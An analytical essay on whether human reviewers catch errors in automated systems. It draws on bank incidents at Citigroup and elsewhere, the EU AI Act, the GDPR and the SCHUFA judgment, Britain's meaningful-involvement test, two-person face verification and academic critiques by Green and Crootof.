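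Within 11 days the bank had added the two missing hard stops, reduced the limit for individual orders from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. This speed suggests the changes were not technically difficult. The FCA fined the bank £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

The new limit on whole orders is still crude. At $4 billion, it is about 70 times the order that the trader meant to place. It would not stop a mistaken order for $1.4 billion, the amount actually sold that morning, so the bank still needs other checks for smaller errors. But a limit this high should rarely interrupt a genuine order. A trader with a genuine $5 billion order can probably wait for a manager to release it, unlike the patients in Philadelphia who needed drugs that the hard stop on warfarin prescriptions delayed.

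### Monitors who looked for the cause elsewhere

The bank also had staff who watched orders as they traded. The team responsible for this desk was on leave, and eight minutes before the error it had handed its work to colleagues who normally watched outside clients' orders. The software sent them 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and they escalated none. While the market fell, they called other trading desks and read the news to find out why.

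A second monitoring team used a system that had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the first team 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the trade. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

At 09:07, 11 minutes after the order went through, the trader opened a separate screen showing the desk's overall risk to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. They expected the desk to have a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. Instead, it had an $800 million position that would gain if shares fell, and that position was growing fast. The trader then found the mistake in the order and, after several attempts, cancelled the order.

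### $81 trillion instead of $280

The third incident is known mainly from press reports, with no court judgment or regulator's notice to draw on. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025) carries the Financial Times's account, which is based on an internal document and people familiar with the event.

In March 2024 a check for possible sanctions violations stopped four payments, worth $280 in total, to a customer's account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. Its technology staff told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros. The employee needed to delete the zeros but didn't.

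A second employee, whose job was to check the entry, also missed the error, and the bank processed the payment at the start of the next business day, in April. Ninety minutes after the payment posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the credit several hours later.

No money left the bank because the credit moved only between two of Citigroup's own ledger accounts. Citigroup says its controls would also have stopped any attempt to send the money out. This is easy to believe for $81 trillion, which no bank could pay. But if the employee had entered $280 million, the error would have been harder to notice in the balances and the bank could have paid it.

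The backup screen and Flexcube both required an employee to undo a setting that the software had supplied, on a transaction that didn't fit the normal process. Checkers are probably weakest on such transactions, because they see them too rarely to know what a correct one looks like.

The same month, someone in Citigroup's wealth business made a copy-and-paste error that nearly sent about $6 billion to a client's account, according to The Standard's *Citi copy paste error almost sent US6 billion to wealth account*. The bank caught it on the next business day and has since introduced a companywide tool to vet large, unusual payments. The tool is sensible, but one that judged payments only by size might not have stopped the Revlon payment, because a bank that administers billion-dollar loans sometimes has to send very large repayments.

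### What the successful checks had in common

| | Revlon, 2020 | London trade, 2022 | $81 trillion credit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who passed the entry | Three | One | Two |
| Rules that limited the damage | None | Hard stops on individual orders, suspensions during trading | None before the credit posted |
| How the bank found the error | Discovered the next day | The trader saw it after 11 minutes | A third employee saw it after 90 minutes |
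| Information that exposed it | Not stated in the appeals court's summary | The desk's overall risk | The bank's account balances |
| Result | About $894 million of principal sent by mistake | $1.4 billion of shares sold, $48 million lost | No money left the bank |

In the two later incidents, the people who noticed the error were looking at its effects, while those who missed it had been looking at the entry or a field beside it. The clearest example is the London trader, who missed the error on the order screen but recognised it within minutes on the risk screen, so lack of ability can't explain the difference. The trader may also have been more alert once the figures were moving.

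The automatic rules in London acted faster than any person could, and did so even though the trader wanted to proceed. But they could only compare the orders with fixed limits and had no information about what the trader intended. The trader, who knew the intended size, could recognise a much smaller discrepancy, but only when a screen showed the real position.

A bank can combine these strengths by asking for the intended result separately. The trader could enter "$58 million" before building the order, and the software could hold the order if its value, calculated from a different source of prices, differed from that figure by more than a few per cent. For the Revlon payment, the bank's records already contained the expected total.

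### Why these incidents can't give a catch rate

Newspapers and regulators describe these payments and trades because something went wrong with them. The Revlon payment therefore doesn't show that three approvals are useless, nor does the London trade show that soft warnings never work. Even if Citibank's three-person approval stopped 999 of every 1,000 faulty payments, the one that got through could look like the Revlon payment. Traders may cancel wrong orders every day after reading a warning, and nobody outside the bank would hear about it.

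Citigroup's internal count of near misses has a similar limitation. The Irish Times reports that in 2024 the bank had ten cases in which it processed a wrong amount of $1 billion or more and recovered the money, down from 13 the year before. A drop that small could easily be due to chance. The count also leaves out errors that checkers stopped before the bank processed them, which would show how useful the checkers are. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so comprehensive public data isn't available to show whether ten is a lot. Several former regulators and risk managers said that near misses of this size were unusual.

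Citigroup could learn more by auditing its ordinary payments and planting errors for reviewers to catch. Some of the planted errors should be in unusual transactions that depend on an obscure setting, because a test with only mistyped amounts would not have revealed the mistaken belief about the PRINCIPAL box that Ravi, Raj and Fratta shared.

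## European and British rules on who must review a decision

Citigroup decided for itself that three people should approve a large payment, but European and British law now requires or strongly encourages human involvement in many decisions about individuals. These laws mostly describe the reviewer, her training and her powers, and none sets a minimum share of errors she must catch.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

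The AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring or deciding who gets public benefits. It divides oversight between the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* mainly concerns the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its outputs, override them and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone probably won't achieve much, since Skitka's students followed bad advice despite warnings and the physicians in Pakistan did so despite training.

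The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Some advisers in Poland's employment service would have failed this test because their managers forbade overrides. The caseworker at the benefit agency might pass it without ever opening a payroll record. A regulator could argue that someone with 36 seconds per claim lacks the necessary support, but the article sets no minimum time. California's law on insurance denials is more specific because it lists what the reviewer has to consider.

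Neither article generally requires a person to approve each output. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, so some systems may need only a supervisor who watches overall performance and can press a stop button.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Almost none of this applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. It cites late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities.

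| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on real-time remote face recognition (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Organisations must support their staff's knowledge of AI (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Human oversight of systems listed by use, such as credit scoring and benefits (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
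| Human oversight of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the dates for high-risk systems. The duty on AI knowledge has been weakened, and organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff reach a sufficient level.

If a system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the rules will cover it only once its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an unchanged credit-scoring system from 2026 indefinitely, although few banks go long without changing such software. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change, so a European benefit agency that bought its software this year might have more than three and a half years before Article 26 applied to it.

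### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

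Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, organisations have an incentive to add a person who does very little. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a related way of avoiding the rule. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described the method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision.

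The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the agency would have no decision to explain and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The German court that referred the case said a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

The judgment shifts the focus from whether a person took part in the decision to how much she affected it. But "draws strongly" is a vague standard, and the court did not say how often a lender must depart from the score to fall outside it.

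### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 for decisions made on or after 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

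A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person, for example by calculating a credit score. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, a 2023 judgment that British courts don't have to follow.

An organisation can usually make such decisions if it tells people about them, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

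In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. According to Chambers, the ICO expects a person to be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and to have the authority to change it. Assigned review without a hold could fail this test, because the letter may go out before the caseworker looks at the claim. In its audit guidance, the ICO adds that reviewers should be independent and have a manageable caseload, and that organisations should log each override with the reason for it. In its impact assessment for the new guidance (2026), the ICO mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

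### An officer who approves 99% of scores in 20 seconds each

Suppose a loan officer sees each applicant's credit score and the software's recommendation to lend or refuse. She can change the recommendations, but she accepts 99% of them and spends 20 seconds on each application. Is her involvement meaningful?

A 99% agreement rate doesn't by itself show whether the officer is making her own decisions. Suppose the software accepts 900 of 1,000 applicants and refuses 100, and the officer changes ten of its recommendations. If all ten were refusals, she overturned a tenth of the refusals, which suggests that she was making her own decisions. If all ten were acceptances, every applicant the software refused stayed refused. A regulator should ask for the override rate among refusals, since those are the decisions that people need protection from.

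The 20 seconds matter more, but it makes a difference whether they are an average. An officer who spends 10 seconds on 95% of applications and three and a half minutes on the other 5% averages 20 seconds, and she may be sorting sensibly. But if she spends 20 seconds on every application, including the doubtful ones, she can't be reading bank statements or checking whether a recorded debt belongs to someone else with the same name.

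A regulator should also check whether the officer has anything to review besides the score. If she doesn't, more time would not help her, just as studying the billing codes for longer would not have helped Cigna's doctors.

An officer who sees only the score, spends 20 seconds on each case and never overturns a refusal would very probably fail the British test. Under SCHUFA, the company that calculated the score would probably also be making an automated decision. If she instead opened the documents in doubtful cases and overturned a tenth of refusals, her bank would have a reasonable defence, though it would need records to prove that she did this.

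If a bank's routine approval fails the test, a bank in the EU would need one of the exceptions, most likely the one for contracts, and would have to offer a real review to anyone who asked. A British bank could usually carry on if it provided the safeguards. It might do better to drop the routine approval and spend the time on people who object to a refusal. Checking 1,000 applications for 20 seconds each takes about five and a half hours, which would allow almost 17 minutes for each of 20 objections. But many people who are wrongly refused never object, so the bank should spend some of that time on a random sample of the other refusals.

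### Two people to confirm a face

The AI Act requires item-level approval for one kind of output, matches from remote biometric identification systems. These systems recognise people at a distance, usually by comparing a face on camera with a database. Article 14(5) places a hold on each match by barring the deployer from acting on it until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The system's logs must identify the people who verified each match, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*.

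The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception because police are among the main users of this technology. Their mistakes can also lead to wrongful detention. If member states use the exception widely, the rule will mostly protect people from being wrongly turned away by private organisations.

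The article also leaves open how separate the two checks must be. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and suggests that automatic log entries may be enough to record both checks. The operator has seen the software's answer, and nothing in the article prevents the second person from seeing the operator's. The log could therefore show checks by two people even if the second check was primed, as the Sydney nurses' checks were.

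Checking faces is harder than most people expect. White, Kemp and colleagues tested Australian passport officers in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014). When the officers compared a photograph with a person standing in front of them, they accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. They did no better than students on similar tests. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to how long they had been in the job.

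Requiring two confirmations should reduce false matches. If two such officers worked independently and both had to confirm a match, they would accept about 2% of wrong matches (0.14 × 0.14) instead of 14%, but reject about 12% of correct matches instead of 6%. That seems a good trade for a rule meant to stop wrongful accusations.

The real benefit is probably smaller because some pairs of faces look alike to everyone, so two officers can make the same mistake, as Citigroup's three approvers did. If 5 of every 100 wrong matches would fool any officer, two officers would both accept about 6 of the 100 even if they erred independently on the rest. Face recognition makes this worse because it searches a large database for the most similar faces, so its wrong matches tend to be unusually close look-alikes. In a 2015 study by White, Dunn and colleagues, people who examined candidate lists from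 a passport system made errors on more than half of the searches for adults. Trained passport officers did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points but still made many errors.

Other experiments support combining judgements. Dowsett and Burton (2015) found that pairs who worked together matched faces more accurately than individuals, mostly because the pair adopted its better member's answers. In a 2018 study of forensic examiners, Phillips and colleagues found that averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's gave better results than averaging two examiners' ratings. A deployer can't get the benefit of combining human and algorithm just by having a person confirm the software's match, because the match may influence her, as it did people in the face-matching experiments on the order of advice. The deployer would do better to choose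 verifiers by testing them on difficult faces than by their years of experience.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters over the 2018 theft of watches from a shop. They held him for about 30 hours, although he had not been at the shop during the theft. Kashmir Hill described the case in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (The New York Times, 2020).

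The state police had run a blurred image from the shop's camera through face recognition software, which returned Williams's driving licence photograph among its candidates. An examiner chose it and sent the Detroit police a report warning that it was "not a positive identification". The police then showed six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She picked Williams, though she had not witnessed the theft and had only seen the video.

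Two people had therefore linked Williams to the thief, so the arrest did not rest "solely" on the software's output, and a rule against relying solely on the machine might not have protected him. The two-person rule might not have protected him either, since both people judged his resemblance to the same poor footage. The contractor's choice was not really separate evidence, because the software had found someone who resembled the thief and it was unsurprising that she saw the resemblance too.

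The police could have learned more by asking Williams where he had been. At the time of the theft he was driving home from work, and he had posted a video from his car. When Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed not to arrest people solely because of a face recognition result or a photo line-up that directly followed one. Detectives must now look for a different kind of evidence, which would probably have helped Williams more than a third person comparing the same faces.

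### Green's objection

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies from around the world, including 23 laws or proposed laws. His argument has two steps:

1. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes.
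2. The policies nevertheless make it acceptable for governments to use flawed algorithms. Agencies and the companies that sell the software gain a false sense of security, and can pass responsibility for harm to the junior employee who made the final click.

Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. He does not want to ban algorithms from government or let software decide without people.

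Plenty of evidence supports his first step. For example, the paid testers approved dangerous commands, and the laboratory staff made an AI model worse at catching sample mix-ups. But his conclusion is too general. Technologists at a Chinese hospital caught five faulty blood samples that the software would have released, and Swedish radiologists did well when AI helped direct their attention. People seem to do much better when they have evidence that the software lacks, or when they see fewer cases with a higher share of errors.

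His second step is partly a claim about what governments would do without these policies, which is difficult to test. They might reject a bad algorithm in some cases. But Michigan let its software accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud with no human review, so removing the false comfort of human oversight doesn't necessarily make governments more cautious.

Green's proposal is stronger than his diagnosis. If the benefit agency had to publish its reviewers' catch rate before using the software, it would have to measure that rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how authorities could assess oversight under Article 14, with methods that range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would not address Green's objection, because an agency can tick "trained" and "authorised" for a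 reviewer who catches no errors. An experiment could address it, but the agency would have to repeat the experiment because the software and the reviewers' habits change.

### The moral crumple zone

Green's worry about junior employees builds on Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One example in her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although the designers had given them a misleading instrument.

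If a newspaper finds that the bank refused hundreds of creditworthy people, the loan officer's name is on every refusal, but the file doesn't name the manager who set her target or the company that built the score. The two people who verify a face match in Europe could be in the same position, because the EU AI Act requires the log to name them but not to record what each of them could see.

Blaming the nearest person is sometimes fair. RaDonda Vaught was holding the vial and could have read the label. A reasonable test is whether a careful person with the same screen, time and authority would have caught the error. An organisation can check this by giving the same case to several of its reviewers without telling them the outcome. If most of them also miss the error, the organisation should change the screen or the workload before it disciplines anyone.

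The AI Act gives reviewers some protection by placing the duties on providers and deployers rather than on the employee who oversees the system, but it cannot stop a manager from blaming that employee.

### Reasons for review besides catching errors

Crootof and colleagues answer Green differently. They point out that correcting errors and bias is one of many reasons lawmakers put people into automated decisions, and they list eight other kinds of role. The table applies these eight to the loan officer who spends 20 seconds on every application.

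| Role | What the person is there to do | Does the 20-second officer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Stop the system or take over when it fails | Only if she notices the failure and can assess loans without the software |
| Justification | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | No, if she knows only the score |
| Dignity | Ensure that a human being considers the applicant | Hardly |
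| Accountability | Answer for the decision or bear liability | Her name is on it, but she can explain very little |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that something has been done | She is visible proof that the bank has a reviewer |
| Friction | Slow the process down | By 20 seconds |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job for a human | Yes |
| Interface | Help people to deal with the system | No, since she never speaks to them |

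Review can therefore be worthwhile even if it catches few errors, so not all human involvement should be judged by its catch rate. Meeting applicants after a refusal, listening to them and explaining the reasons may be more respectful than sending a letter, even if the officer rarely changes the result. But this is a weak defence of the 20-second approval, which mainly keeps someone in a job and lets the bank point to a reviewer.

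Crootof and colleagues share much of Green's scepticism. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid, and recommend regulating the person and machine together, as regulators already do for railways and nuclear reactors.

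Lawmakers who followed this advice would have to say which role they meant, because the roles call for different working conditions. Someone responsible for stopping a failing system needs a clear view of its overall performance and regular practice at running things without it, and may go months without changing an output. Hearing applicants requires time with each of them. If the bank gives both jobs to the loan officer and measures her by the number of applications she clears, she will probably do neither well.
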